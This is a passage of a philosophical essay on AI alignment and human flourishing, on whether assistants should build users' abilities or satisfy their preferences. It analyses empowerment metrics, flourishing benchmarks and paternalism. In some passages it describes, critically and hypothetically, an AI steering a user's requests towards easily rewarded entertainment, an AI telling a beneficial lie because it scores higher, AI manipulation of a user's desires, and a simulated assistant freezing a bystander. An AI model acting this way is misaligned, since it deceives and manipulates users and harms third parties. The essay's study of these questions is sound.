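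The argument depends on Harriet's knowing whether the hotel suits her. Suppose instead that the numbers measure how much the cello would develop Irene's abilities, and that her answer is unrelated to this. If she says yes 60 per cent of the time, asking is worth only 0.6 × 10 = 6, and the AI would do better to enrol her without asking. People are surely better than this at judging what will develop them, but Russell's calculation supports deference only to the extent that a person's choices track whatever the machine is trying to promote. People's choices track their preferences more closely than they track their perfection, so a perfectionist who wants the AI to defer has to rely more on his other reasons.

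Russell himself worries about what he calls enfeeblement. Each generation has kept civilisation going by teaching the next what it knew, which he estimates has taken about a trillion person-years of teaching and learning. If machines can run everything, people lose much of their incentive to learn and may end up unable to take back control. He mentions E. M. Forster's story *The Machine Stops* (1909), in which people live underground and depend on a machine that nobody fully understands and that eventually breaks down.

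This worry differs from the worry about thin lives, because civilisation might collapse if nobody understood the power grid, but it won't collapse because Irene can't play the cello. A desire theorist can fully share Russell's worry, since almost everyone wants the power to stay on. But Russell also wants people to value autonomy and ability for their own sake, and his proposal doesn't ensure that they will. A machine that realises people's preferences will help them to be capable if they want to be, but has no reason to object if they stop caring. Russell compares people's position to that of a child who realises that a parent could tie his shoelaces but is choosing not to. He doubts that people would accept being treated as children for ever, and looks to cultural change to preserve the preference for ability. The machine can't be relied on to do this, because its only objective is to serve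 whatever preferences people have.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of AI alignment research, proposed a form of informed preference in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). A superintelligent AI would work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had developed further together. It would act only where these extrapolated wishes agreed. The proposal concerns humanity as a whole, but three of the difficulties Yudkowsky discussed also apply to a single person. He used "spread" for uncertainty about what someone would want, "muddle" for wishes that contradict one another, and "distance" for how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as she is now.

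Distance is a useful idea in Irene's case. If the AI calculates that a wiser Irene would play the cello, it can explain this in a sentence and she will see the point, because she once wanted to play. If it calculates that a wiser Irene would give up music and friends to study the topology of four-dimensional spaces, she will find the advice baffling and would have to trust a calculation she can't check. An AI could reasonably pursue the first kind of wish much more confidently than the second, even if it were equally sure of both.

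The condition about being "the people we wished we were" also makes the proposal less neutral than a list of facts. It gives weight to Irene's ideals for herself, so it would count in favour of the cello if she wished she persevered more. But if she is at ease with her laziness, the condition adds nothing, and a perfectionist will still think the AI has missed something.

### The norms of a good assistant

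Russell and Yudkowsky both start from preferences and try to identify the right ones. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, think that this is the wrong starting point. They describe the dominant approach to alignment as "preferentist", and divide it into four theses:

1. People's behaviour is well modelled as roughly maximising the satisfaction of their preferences, which a utility or reward function can represent by giving each outcome a number.
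2. To be a rational agent is to maximise expected utility, and developers should design and analyse AI systems by this standard.
3. An AI aligned with one person should act to satisfy that person's preferences as far as possible.
4. An AI aligned with many people should do the same for their combined preferences.

Desire theory is not on this list. A desire theorist, who believes that a life goes well when the person gets what she wants, could still reject the third thesis, for instance because an AI that tried to maximise her satisfaction would make too many mistakes. An objectivist could accept the thesis as a rule for AI because he distrusts developers who have theories about the good life.

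One argument against the first thesis is that behaviour shows less than engineers usually suppose. In a standard model, the probability of choosing an option is proportional to e^(βU), where U is the option's expected utility and β measures how reliably the person picks what is best for her. Suppose Irene chooses a film over the cello on 90 evenings out of 100. The odds are nine to one, so β times the gap in utility is the natural logarithm of 9, or about 2.2. If β is 1, the gap is 2.2. If β is 0.1, because her choices follow utility less reliably, the gap is 22. The AI can't determine which is right from her choices alone.

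Her mistakes may not be random either. Starting to practise is unpleasant, so she may put it off every evening. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that people depart from the best choice in systematic ways, which a model with random errors doesn't capture. They also cite Armstrong and Mindermann's result that even a bias towards simpler explanations doesn't let a machine rule out that a person is doing her best to get what she least wants.

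A further objection is that some preferences are incomplete. Irene might have no preference between an evening of practice and an evening at the cinema. If she valued them exactly equally, adding a free box of chocolates to the cinema trip would make her prefer it. But the chocolates may well make no difference, because she values both music and company and has never weighed one against the other. A reward function gives each evening a number, so it has to rank one above the other or treat them as exactly equal, and either would misdescribe her preferences.

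On this view, people construct their preferences from their values and reasons, and expected utility theory doesn't specify which preferences they ought to have. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues still think reward learning suits narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade one consideration against another, such as buying groceries, planning a trip or solving mathematics homework. This is a sensible way to sort Irene's requests. An AI could learn how she trades price against quality when it renews her insurance, but it couldn't learn how to fill her days in the same way. Homework is a weaker example, given what happened to the students who practised with GPT Base.

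A system that optimises across many kinds of task has a further fault, which matters for people like Irene. Suppose the AI's reward depends on the state of the world and on what she has asked for, and it tries to maximise the total over time:

U = R(s₁, c₁) + R(s₂, c₂) + … + R(s_T, c_T)

where s is the state at each step and c is the context, meaning her current instructions. Entertaining her is easy and earns 9 a day. Teaching her the cello is hard and earns 4. Over a month, the AI collects 270 if she asks only for entertainment and 120 if she asks only for lessons. It therefore has an incentive to steer her towards asking for entertainment, even though it would teach her as well as it could if she asked.

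The paper suggests removing this incentive by making the AI's own preferences incomplete. Given a fixed schedule of requests, the AI would rank the possible outcomes and pursue the best one. But it would not rank a month of entertainment requests against a month of lesson requests, so it would gain nothing by influencing which Irene made. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues admit that nobody yet knows how to build this at scale. The result would be more like a tool than a guardian. It would have no motive to lure Irene away from the cello or to remind her of it.

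For assistants that help with the whole of someone's life, they propose a different target, "the normative ideal of a good assistant". An AI should meet the standards that suit its social role, and everyone with a stake in those standards should help negotiate them. Developers should use a person's informed preferences where they can, but rely on the norms of the role when those preferences change or conflict.

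Human roles give some idea of how this might work. A secretary who refuses to give Irene a telephone number because she ought to look it up herself is a bad secretary, but a cello teacher who refuses to play her pieces for her is doing the job properly. The teacher's refusal doesn't override Irene's preferences, since she came to learn. Norms of this kind explain better than any of the five accounts why the same refusal can be insolent in one situation and helpful in another. People who disagree about well-being could also agree on these norms, just as patients and doctors accept rules about consent without sharing a theory of health.

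The proposal is hard to apply to an AI that can do nearly anything, because such an AI has no settled role. If Irene asks for gloves, it could be acting as her teacher or her supplier. It could ask her which she wants, but she might say "supplier" whenever practice was going badly. The norms of teaching also rest on the belief that learning is good for pupils. If we asked what the norms should be for a companion that will be with someone for forty years, we would soon be arguing about whether understanding and achievement are good for that person. The proposal makes that argument public, which is better than leaving it to a company's engineers, but we would still need to have it.

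### When the machine plays better

Suppose Irene practises for ten years without the gloves. At sixty she can play the prelude of Bach's first cello suite respectably, but the AI could at any moment play it better than she ever will. Has she achieved anything?

On Bradford's definition, she has, because her playing is both difficult and competent, even if something else could do it better. Computers have beaten the best human chess players since the late 1990s, and people still spend years learning the game. But Lee Sedol, one of the greatest Go players, retired in 2019, three years after losing to a computer, saying that even if he became the best player, there was now an entity that nobody could defeat. Perhaps he wanted to be the best there is, while most chess players want to play well. A superior machine rules out only the first aim. Few people have ever been the best in the world at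 anything, so this loss would be slight for most people, though severe for a few.

Effort would also stop being useful, which could affect far more people. The philosopher Bernard Suits explored this in *The Grasshopper* (1978), which defines playing a game as the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. A golfer wants the ball in the hole but accepts a rule against carrying it there by hand, because the rule makes golf possible. Suits then imagined a utopia in which machines supply everything people need and computers already hold all knowledge. John Striver gets bored there and decides to build houses, and William Seeker wants to work out scientific truths without looking them up. Both refuse an easier way to get what they want, so by Suits's definition they are playing games.

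The book's hero, the grasshopper of the fable, concludes that playing games is the ideal of existence. But he also has a vision in which the people of utopia learn that their carpentry and science are only games, decide that their lives have been worthless, and vanish. Hurka was more optimistic about games in *Games and the Good* (2006). He argued that difficulty gives an activity value of its own, so a hard game can be well worth playing even if its goal is trivial, such as getting a ball into a hole.

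Irene may not be playing a game. Ten years of practice would be a very inefficient way to have Bach played in the house, but if she wants to play Bach herself, no machine can do that more efficiently, because a machine's playing is not hers. The same is true of understanding a proof or being somebody's friend. Machines threaten the point of an activity mainly when people care about a result that could exist without their involvement, such as a house or a cure. Objective-list theorists and perfectionists therefore have less to fear from a capable AI than they might expect, as long as the goods they care about consist in what a person does. The threat is greater for those who think the Wright brothers' lives went better because they actually flew. If an AI has invented everything first, people can copy its inventions but will seldom achieve that kind of success themselves.

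The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the problem harder in *Deep Utopia* (2024). He distinguishes a world in which people no longer need to work from one in which they no longer need to do anything for the sake of something else. In the second world, technology could give Irene an athlete's physique without exercise, or rewire her brain overnight so that she woke up able to play. Her practice would then be as needless as Striver's carpentry, even if her goal is to play.

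The five accounts disagree again about the rewiring. If Irene wanted only to be able to play, an AI guided by her actual preferences would give her that ability. A perfectionist would be only half satisfied, because she would exercise a fine ability every day but would not have developed it. A list theorist who follows Bradford would say that her music was real but was not an achievement. That is an odd thing to say about somebody who can play the Bach suites from memory, but it seems right, since we would admire her playing without congratulating her on it.

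Bostrom thinks a good deal could survive. People could feel great pleasure, appreciate beauty and truth much more richly than we do, and do things for their own sake. They could also adopt artificial purposes by setting goals that only their own effort can reach, or even by having technology implant such goals. A perfectionist might welcome an implanted passion for the cello, although this would be uncomfortably like the conditioning in *Brave New World*. Most convincingly, Bostrom suggests that other people and shared traditions give us purposes that no machine can take over. If Irene's niece wants Irene to play at her wedding, a better performance by an AI is no substitute. She also has to practise, unless her niece would be just as happy if Irene acquired the skill overnight.

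In *Living By Your Own Strength* (2008), Yudkowsky considers how being spared needless effort can make people dependent. Hunter-gatherers made their own bows, baskets and flutes, while modern people use tools they could neither make nor explain. He considers this a real loss, though not one that always outweighs the benefits. Carving her own cello would not make Irene live more by her own strength, or at least few people would think the difference worth ten more years. But she might reasonably want to understand her instrument, and to know that she could manage without the AI for a month. In *Amputation of Destiny*, from the same year, Yudkowsky complains that humans in the Culture, Iain M. Banks's fictional civilisation, have pleasant lives and plenty to do but are no longer the main characters in their own history, because vastly superior Minds run everything.

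### A whole society like Irene

The journalist Kelsey Piper takes up this complaint in her 2026 essay *What happens if we build it and nobody dies?* She thinks that even if AI goes well and makes the world extremely rich, people might still have little to look forward to. In her view, an AI that powerful ought to let us build a world we are eager to live in, rather than one we are unhappily resigned to. Hanania (2026), in *Humans Were Never in Control*, finds the essay annoying and tells readers to "stop demanding the impossible".

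The claim in his title is largely true of history. Almost nobody chose the industrial revolution, and Irene had no more say over the insurance industry than she will have over the AI. If Piper's complaint were only that ordinary people would not steer civilisation, it would apply to every age. But people have always had some control over smaller things, such as how well they did their job and whether they kept up an instrument. Irene's request would give up her control over these smaller things, and she might miss it even though she never had control over history.

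Polling suggests that many people share Piper's misgivings. Teslo (2026), in *Building an unpopular world*, discusses a Blue Rose Research survey that asked just over 2,000 American adults about the futures that AI companies present as success. Sixty-five per cent rejected a world without work, 20 per cent welcomed it and 15 per cent were unsure. Sixty-eight per cent wanted humans to make all major decisions. Teslo thinks people sense that such a future would erode their control and agency.

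If that is right, developers who claim to serve people's preferences should hesitate to build this future, whatever they think about perfectionism. In *Handing over humanity* (2026), Teslo describes a lab employee who expects a benevolent AI to rule permanently but says he would prefer a different outcome. But the survey can't show that people want effort for its own sake. Respondents who reject a world without work may be afraid of poverty, whereas Irene has a secure income. They may also prefer the world they know, as many people did in the experiments with Nozick's machine. In Irene's position, many respondents might ask for exactly what she asks for.

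Collier (2026), in *After Work, We’ll Have Each Other*, notes a growing consensus that relationships will be what is left for people when machines do everything else. She fears that this is correct, and looks at eighteenth-century aristocrats, who had no need to work, to see what such a life might be like. Brennan (2026), in *Blahtopias*, quotes her account of the duc de Saint-Simon, a courtier at Versailles who spent much of his life litigating over heraldic emblems and who could wear what on his head in front of a duke. Brennan calls such a future a "blahtopia", a world that is "just kind of blah" but not horrible.

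Saint-Simon is a warning to anyone who thinks that leisure and company are enough. His quarrels took considerable ingenuity, so a perfectionist can't dismiss them as idleness and has to say, as with the grass-counter, that the aims were too trivial. But he is only one man, and he had a fixed hierarchy to fight over. He also wrote memoirs, without needing to, that people still read nearly three centuries later. Chapman (2026) gives a reason for modest hope in *Meaning after an AI eucatastrophe*, arguing that if people survive and remain human, they won't be very different from what they are now, however strange the world becomes. Presumably some would spend their time on quarrels like Saint-Simon's, and others would learn the cello.

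Irene's neighbours partly determine which of these she becomes. She might not care to play alone but would love to play in an amateur orchestra, and thirty other people in her town might feel the same. If each of them has an AI that asks only what its own user wants, they may all choose films, since there is no orchestra to join. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues criticise alignment methods for treating preferences as "asocial", as if what one person wants did not depend on anyone else. Here that assumption would leave thirty-one people with their second choice. Even an AI that followed only preferences would have a reason to ask all of them whether they would play if the others did.

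## Can strengthening people be made a target that is trained and measured?

Training an AI to make people more capable is harder than telling it to ask thirty-one people whether they would join an orchestra, because training requires a number that rises as people get stronger. Training on ordinary preferences doesn't seem to teach an AI to strengthen people. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts designed to draw disempowering answers from Claude, sampled several answers to each, and kept the one that a standard preference model scored highest. This didn't lower the rate of disempowering answers or raise it much. They suggest that developers build preference models that explicitly reward empowerment.

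Anyone who proposes a measure of how much an AI strengthens people has to consider how a very capable AI would raise the score, since the easiest way may not make anybody stronger. The measure will also favour some theory of well-being, even if its inventors don't intend it to.

### Counting what a person can bring about

In 2005 the computer scientist Alexander Klyubin and two colleagues proposed a measure they called empowerment, and other researchers have since built assistants that try to raise it in people. It is the greatest possible mutual information between a person's actions and the states of the world that follow:

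empowerment = max [H(S) − H(S | A)]

Here A is what the person does and S is the state that results. H(S) is the uncertainty about that state, in bits, and H(S | A) is the uncertainty left once we know what she did. The maximum is over all the ways she might choose among her actions.

Suppose Irene stands in a hall with four buttons, each of which opens the door to a different room. If she picks a button at random, an onlooker needs two yes-or-no questions to find out where she went, so H(S) is 2. If he saw which button she pressed, he needs none, so H(S | A) is 0 and her empowerment is 2 bits. If all four buttons open the same door, there is nothing to find out, and her empowerment is 0. It is also 0 if each button opens a door at random, because she has no control over which room she enters, and H(S) and H(S | A) are both 2. When chance plays no part, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm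 of the number of different outcomes she can bring about.

Engineers like this measure because an assistant can raise it without knowing what the person wants. *AvE* (2020) describes a robot that works out that opening two more doors would give someone more empowerment, without knowing which room she is heading for. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) uses a variant called effective empowerment, which measures how much information the person's actions actually carry rather than the most they could carry. This is easier to compute, but if Irene always wants the kitchen and always presses its button, her actions carry no information and she scores 0, even though all four doors work.

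### Assistants trained to empower people

Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied the idea to language models that complete a programmer's code. When a programmer types something predictable, her typing has little influence on how the program turns out. Their method, Empower, therefore trains an assistant to write the predictable parts and stop where she has a real choice.

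A language model estimates how likely each next piece of code is, and the method multiplies these probabilities until the product falls below a cut-off. If the next four pieces have probabilities of 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 and 0.5, the running product is 0.95, 0.90, 0.86 and 0.43. With a cut-off of 0.8, the assistant learns to offer the first three pieces and leave the fourth to the programmer.

Ellis and colleagues first tested Empower with another language model playing the programmer. On average, the simulated programmer solved hard problems nearly three times as often with Empower as with an assistant trained to copy the next stretch of code regardless of where the choices lay. They then recruited 18 people, who worked on a problem alone for 25 minutes and for 15 minutes with each of two assistants, Empower and an ordinary model limited to short suggestions. Fourteen said they would rather use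 Empower. It made about 208 suggestions per person, compared with 333 from the other assistant. People accepted 8.1 per cent of Empower's suggestions and 6.2 per cent of the other assistant's, and they deleted less of the code they had accepted from Empower.

The study measured what people liked, accepted and deleted, not whether they could program better afterwards. So it doesn't show that a perfectionist should recommend an assistant that leaves the decisions to the programmer, though that seems plausible. A beginner may need to practise the very things a language model can predict easily, just as Irene plays scales before she attempts any Bach. The rule also gives the assistant more to do as models improve, because a sufficiently powerful one could predict most of a programmer's considered decisions and would then write those for her too.

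Empowering one person can take power away from another. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) studied this in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, using a simulated five-by-five grid. A user and a bystander each walk towards goals while an assistant moves boxes to help the user. The researchers counted the bystander as disempowered if her effective empowerment was lower than it would have been with an assistant that acted at random. They generated 100 layouts for each of four kinds of assistant, and compared assistants that raise the user's empowerment with ones that infer the user's goal and pursue it.

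| What the assistant can do | Bystander disempowered when it raises the user's empowerment | Bystander disempowered when it pursues the user's inferred goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The assistants were not aiming to hurt anyone. One stayed on the bystander's goal because it had no reason to move. Another left the bystander trapped in a corner because the user never needed to go there. The difference in the last row suggests that the choice of objective matters more as assistants become more capable. Yang and colleagues think the goal-pursuing assistant froze the bystander because it treated her movements as interference, while the empowering assistant had already allowed for her random movements.

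They also tried an assistant that maximised the sum of both people's empowerment. In layouts where the ordinary empowering assistant had disempowered the bystander, the new one raised her empowerment in 52 per cent of cases and made no significant difference in the rest. But the user reached significantly fewer goals. The experiments used tiny worlds with simulated people, so we can't infer from the percentages how often real assistants disempower bystanders. The results do show that an assistant can harm a bystander without being designed to, simply because its design doesn't take her into account.

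### Why more options are not more ability

Empowerment counts every outcome a person can bring about, including those nobody cares about. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) constructs an example in which this makes an assistant choose badly. A person has four possible goals and three moves. One assistant blocks all four goals but gives her a board of seven switches that do nothing useful. At each move she can flip one switch or leave the board alone, which makes eight options, so there are 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible histories and her empowerment is 9 bits. The other assistant disables the switches and lets her reach any of the goals. She can reach one of the four goals at any of the three moves, or do nothing, so there are 13 possible histories and her empowerment is only 3.7 bits.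 An assistant that maximises empowerment will therefore block her goals and give her the switches.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also examine a measure that does refer to goals. It measures how much an onlooker could learn from events about what the person was trying to do. This measure fails too. If a machine serves tea whenever she tries to get coffee, and coffee whenever she tries to get tea, an onlooker can always tell which drink she wanted, but she never gets it.

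They conclude that only a measure of whether people can attain their goals gives any guarantee. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, had proposed one, inspired by Sen's view that we should judge how people are doing by what they are able to do and be. For each goal a person might have, the AI estimates the probability C that she would attain it if she tried, with a discount for delay. It uses a model of how people really behave, mistakes included. Her power is then

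power = log₂(C₁² + C₂² + C₃² + …)

Squaring the probabilities favours reliability. Suppose Irene could learn either ten instruments, with a 0.3 probability of getting through a piece on each, or only the cello, with a probability of 1. Without squaring, the ten instruments would total 3 and the cello 1. With squaring, they would total 0.9 and the cello still 1.

When Heitzig and Potham combine the power of many people, they give most weight to those who have least. Suppose one person has 4 bits of power and another has none, or each has 2. In the simplest version of their formula, the equal division scores 1 and the unequal one scores about −0.1. An assistant that followed this formula would have a reason to let Yang's trapped bystander out of her corner. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, cautiously suggest that an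 AI which softly maximises such a measure may be safer than one which maximises utility directly. (Softly here means choosing better actions more often, instead of always pushing for the highest possible score.)

This measure leaves out what the nurse can do without help. Suppose she can reliably carry out 64 procedures with the earpiece and 8 without it, so her power is 6 bits with it and 3 bits without. If her assistant trains her until she can carry out 32 procedures unaided, her unaided power rises to 5 bits, but her power with the earpiece stays at 6. An assistant that counts only her power with the earpiece gains nothing by training her, and loses something if the training takes up her time. It would have a reason to train her if the earpiece might fail, but the perfectionist's complaint was supposed to hold even if the earpiece never failed.

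A designer could count only what a nurse can do with the assistant switched off. This comes closer to measuring her ability, but the assistant could still raise the number by filling the ward with other machines that do the work. To prevent that, the designer would have to fix the tasks and the equipment before testing her, as Bastani and colleagues did when they gave students a test without AI. An assistant that optimised for such a test would teach whatever was on it, as schools often do. But if the test covered most of what nurses do, she would find it hard to pass without becoming a better nurse.

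The score also depends on which goals are on the list. The formula treats all goals alike, so if the list contains a hundred kinds of snack, a well-stocked kitchen adds 6.6 bits, and being able to play the cello as well adds about 0.01. Nussbaum avoided this problem by choosing ten capabilities she thought important. Heitzig and Potham want to avoid such a choice, because a machine would need a deep understanding of human life to judge what is worth being able to do.

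None of these measures fits either side of the dispute about well-being well. A desire theorist sees no benefit in options that a person doesn't want and never will. A perfectionist cares about people exercising their abilities, but a person's power, as measured here, is just as high if she never uses it. The measures suit someone who thinks that an AI should leave people able to live in many different ways and otherwise keep out of their lives. Even this approach has a drawback when people make commitments. Heitzig and Potham are glad that their AI would avoid irreversible changes, but getting married, having a child and giving ten years to one instrument are all hard to reverse. An assistant that cared only about keeping options open would presumably be wary of all three.

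### Scoring answers for flourishing

One can also test whether an AI gives the sort of advice that helps people flourish, rather than measure what people can do. *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Flourishing AI Benchmark for this purpose. It uses 1,229 questions and scores a model's answers in seven areas: character, relationships, happiness, meaning, health, finances and faith.

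The first five areas, and the idea of adding finances, come from Tyler VanderWeele, who directs Harvard's Human Flourishing Program. He chose areas that nearly everyone wants and that people value for their own sake. He recognised that people don't value money for its own sake, but he included finances in a longer version of his measure because money helps to keep the rest secure. He regarded religious community as a path to flourishing rather than one of its main components. The benchmark makes faith a separate area partly because the Barna Group, which studies faith and culture, found that people active in a church tend to flourish more in other respects. That finding supports counting faith as a means to flourishing, but it doesn't show that faith is good in itself, and the benchmark already counts any happiness that faith brings.

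About 70 per cent of the questions have a correct answer. These come mostly from existing tests, so a model earns marks for health by knowing anatomy, and for meaning by answering multiple-choice questions about philosophy. The rest ask for advice, such as how to divide retirement savings. Other language models, acting as experts in each area, judge these answers against 25 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the person can act on the advice. They also judge an answer in any other area it touches on, so if advice about savings mentions talking to one's family, the relationships expert marks it too.

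Each area therefore has three scores: one for correct answers, one for advice on the area's own questions, and one for what the model said about the area when answering other questions. The benchmark combines these with a geometric mean, which multiplies the three scores and takes the cube root. It then combines the seven area scores in the same way, using the seventh root. A low score in one area lowers the total more than it would in an ordinary average, and a score of zero would make the total zero.

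Hilliard and colleagues tested 28 models. OpenAI's o3 came first with 72 out of 100, followed by Gemini 2.5 Flash Thinking with 68 and Grok 3 with 67. The smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B, scored 44. Developers have since replaced all the leading models. None reached 90, the researchers' threshold for strong alignment, which they admit is somewhat arbitrary. Every model did worst on faith, where the average was 35. On faith, o3 scored 74 for correct answers, 43 for advice and 25 for what it said in passing, which gives a geometric mean of 43. Without faith, o3's total would have been 78.

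The sponsor, Gloo, therefore had considerable influence on the result. Gloo, which says its purpose is to shape technology as a force for good, directed the research, employs many of the authors, and helped develop the seven areas with Barna. This doesn't discredit the benchmark, whose paper explains the choice openly. But someone who reads that AI is poorly aligned with human flourishing should know that much of the shortfall is in an area VanderWeele did not treat as a basic part of flourishing.

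The judges are another weakness. One of them, GPT-4o mini, got 6 per cent of the character questions right when the researchers tested it as a model. Across all 28 models, the average score for character was 32 on questions with correct answers and 87 for advice. The models may be better at giving moral advice than at answering questions about it, or the judges may score advice too generously. We can't tell which from the scores alone. Either way, a developer who trained a model to do well on the benchmark would be training it to get high scores from these judges, and the model might learn to add warm remarks about faith and family to its pension advice without improving the advice.

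Even perfect judges would be rating answers rather than their effects, because nobody in the benchmark takes the advice. An answer can be wise, accurate and easy to act on, and still be one of many that have done someone's thinking for them. The scoring may even penalise a model that tries to strengthen its user, because an answer that defers or doesn't address the question gets the lowest possible mark. GPT Tutor's hints might well have received that mark. The seven areas also leave out knowledge and achievement. The nurse is happy and healthy, has a secure income, and may well find her work meaningful, so by the benchmark's standards her life lacks little. The benchmark assumes an objective list, but one chosen largely by asking what nearly everyone wants, which makes it less likely to conflict with a desire theory.

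### Flourishing as an aim for the whole of training

*Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) sets out a programme in which a good benchmark would be only the first step. The paper, by researchers at several universities and at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, compares alignment research to psychology when it mostly studied illness. A model can obey every safety rule and still do little for its users, just as a person can have no diagnosis and still not be living well. The paper also argues that learning from preferences can work against users' deeper aims, since people may prefer flattery to truth, a quick answer to understanding, and further conversation to insight.

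Developers would therefore aim at flourishing at every stage. They would first write tests for it, though Laukkonen and colleagues say that benchmarks for good outcomes are only beginning to appear. They would add good training data as well as remove bad, for example by giving more weight to ethical writing from many cultures and generating examples of wise conduct where real ones are scarce. They would train filters to distinguish moral depth from politeness. The finished model would remember its users so that it could support their well-being over months, as well as answer their latest question. The paper acknowledges that some of these proposals are speculative. Each also depends on somebody's judgement. For example, someone has to label the examples of moral depth that a filter is trained on, and a model trained on what passes the filter may learn only to sound deep.

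*Positive Alignment* describes hedonism, desire theory, objective lists and perfectionism, and declines to choose among them. It argues that they support one another: developing virtues helps people achieve worthwhile goals, which satisfies their desires and makes them happy. That is often true, but a powerful assistant can satisfy the nurse's desires without her developing much, and the programme doesn't say which part of her flourishing should then take priority.

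Laukkonen and colleagues insist that people must set their own goals, and they distinguish guidance that a user has consented to from goals that experts impose. A user may choose a system that simply follows instructions or one that holds her to her long-term aims. They compare this to consulting a doctor, who knows more than the patient but lets the patient decide. Unlike coherent extrapolated volition, their programme doesn't assume that people's wishes would converge if they were wiser.

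This protects people from other people's theories of the good life, but it also brings the programme much closer to desire theory. If Irene tells her AI that she wants films and nothing else, the programme gives it no clear reason to want more for her. Scoring an AI by how fully people reach the goals they have set isn't safe either, because the AI could score well by encouraging easy goals. If Irene said vaguely that she would like to be musical, the AI might help her settle on playing one tune by Christmas with the gloves on. Developers could forbid the AI to influence people's goals at all, but then it couldn't help the student who has never heard of Sanskrit.

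### Aspirations above a fixed floor

Kazeev and Phan (2026) trust people's goals less in *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*. They argue that widely shared preferences often damage the societies that hold them, so an AI that faithfully reflected every community's values would also reproduce corruption and prejudice. They would train every AI to be competent within the limits of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. People could differ about anything within these limits, but no community could vote to loosen them. Kazeev and Phan believe people want this on reflection, even if they reward flattery in the moment.

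The floor's advantage is that developers can check much of it without asking whether users approve. They can test accuracy by comparing a model's forecasts with what happens, and honesty by checking whether the confidence it expresses matches the probabilities it computes. They can judge competence by results they specify in advance, such as whether a business survives or a patient recovers.

But the competence in question is the AI's. The nurse's earpiece could be accurate, honest, lawful and superbly competent, and pass every one of these tests while she learned nothing. Kazeev and Phan say the user's goal determines which results count. By that standard, the earpiece succeeds if the nurse's goal is to get her patients safely through the shift, but it would count as a failure if her goal is to become a good nurse and somebody tested her without it. The floor is therefore not a theory of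 well-being, and someone who wants an AI to strengthen people would have to add to it.

The proposal is most useful for its treatment of lies told for someone's own good. An AI that learns from results will discover that false confidence often helps people, because a patient who overrates a treatment is more likely to keep taking it. Suppose Irene has a 40 per cent chance of keeping up the cello after honest encouragement, and a 60 per cent chance if her AI tells her that she has a rare gift. If perseverance earns 100 points and a lie loses 15, honesty scores 40 and the lie scores 60 − 15 = 45, so the AI lies. A heavier penalty would stop this lie but not one that did enough good to outweigh it. Kazeev and Phan therefore treat honesty as a constraint, so the AI may choose only among honest options, however much good a lie would do. They regard this sort of lie as the mirror image of flattery,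 which deceives people to win their approval rather than to improve their results.

Any target for strengthening people needs a constraint like this, since a measure of Irene's unaided playing would reward the lie about her gift just as a measure of perseverance does. Kazeev and Phan would still let the AI choose what to emphasize and when to tell people things, as an honest doctor does. But a powerful AI would be much better than a doctor at choosing the truths that will change someone's mind. Every evening for a year, it could tell Irene another true story about somebody who took up an instrument at fifty and was glad they did.

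## When does strengthening people become paternalism?

If an AI tells Irene a true story every evening about someone who took up an instrument at fifty, it hasn't lied to her or stopped her from doing anything. Many people would still feel that it was trying to steer her, and would object even if they agreed that taking up the cello would be good for her. To decide whether they are right, we have to consider how the AI influences her as well as what it influences her to do.

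### Offering, persuading, withholding and shaping

Paternalism is interfering with or steering a person for her own good, against her will or without her consent. Manipulation is influencing a person by bypassing her reasoning. A casino that removes its clocks so that gamblers lose track of time is manipulating them, but not paternalistically, because it does this for money. A father who openly locks up the biscuits for his children's good is being paternalistic without manipulating them.

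If the AI mentions that a beginners' cello class starts on Tuesday, it does neither. Irene can ignore the offer, and she has one more option than before. The offer would turn into pressure only if the AI kept mentioning the class after she asked it to stop.

Persuasion can also be innocent. In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill held that we may reason with someone for his own good, persuade him and even entreat him, but not compel him. So the AI may argue that Irene would get more out of the cello than out of films, as long as it argues honestly and she decides. The evening stories are more doubtful. Each one is true, but the AI leaves out the people who gave up after a month and sold their cellos, so Irene will overestimate her chances. If it also saves the stories for evenings when she is lonely and easily swayed, it is relying on her loneliness rather than on any reason to play. A rough test is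 whether the AI could tell her how it chose a story without spoiling the effect. The stories would probably fail. The test doesn't catch everything, since people can know exactly how a slot machine hooks them and still get hooked.

Withholding the motorised gloves is paternalistic if the AI thinks Irene is better off without them and she hasn't agreed to this. If the AI is her only practical source of gloves, its refusal works like a ban, even if nobody owes her any. An aunt who won't lend her nephew money for a motorbike hasn't interfered with him in this way, because he can go to a bank. If the AI also pretends that the gloves are broken, it deceives Irene.

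Suppose instead that the AI adds cello music to the films Irene watches and seats her beside a cellist at every dinner it arranges, until she wants to play and believes the idea was her own. This is both paternalistic and manipulative, and mistakes of this kind are very hard to correct. If the cello is wrong for her, she can turn down an offer, answer an argument or complain about a refusal, but she won't see anything to complain about once the AI has changed what she wants.

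No theory of well-being settles which of these things the AI may do. A doctor can be certain that a blood transfusion would save a Jehovah's Witness and still have no right to give it to her if she refuses. This applies to desire theories as much as to perfectionism. If Irene would get more of what she wants over her lifetime by believing a lie about her talent, desire theory implies that the lie would be good for her, but not that anyone may tell it to her.

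### Mill on choosing for oneself

Mill thought a person's own way of "laying out his existence" is the best because it is his own. He compared our powers of judgement to muscles, which improve only with use, and said that someone who lets other people choose his plan of life needs no faculty except an ape's ability to imitate. If he is right, an AI that picks the cello for Irene takes something from her even if it picks well.

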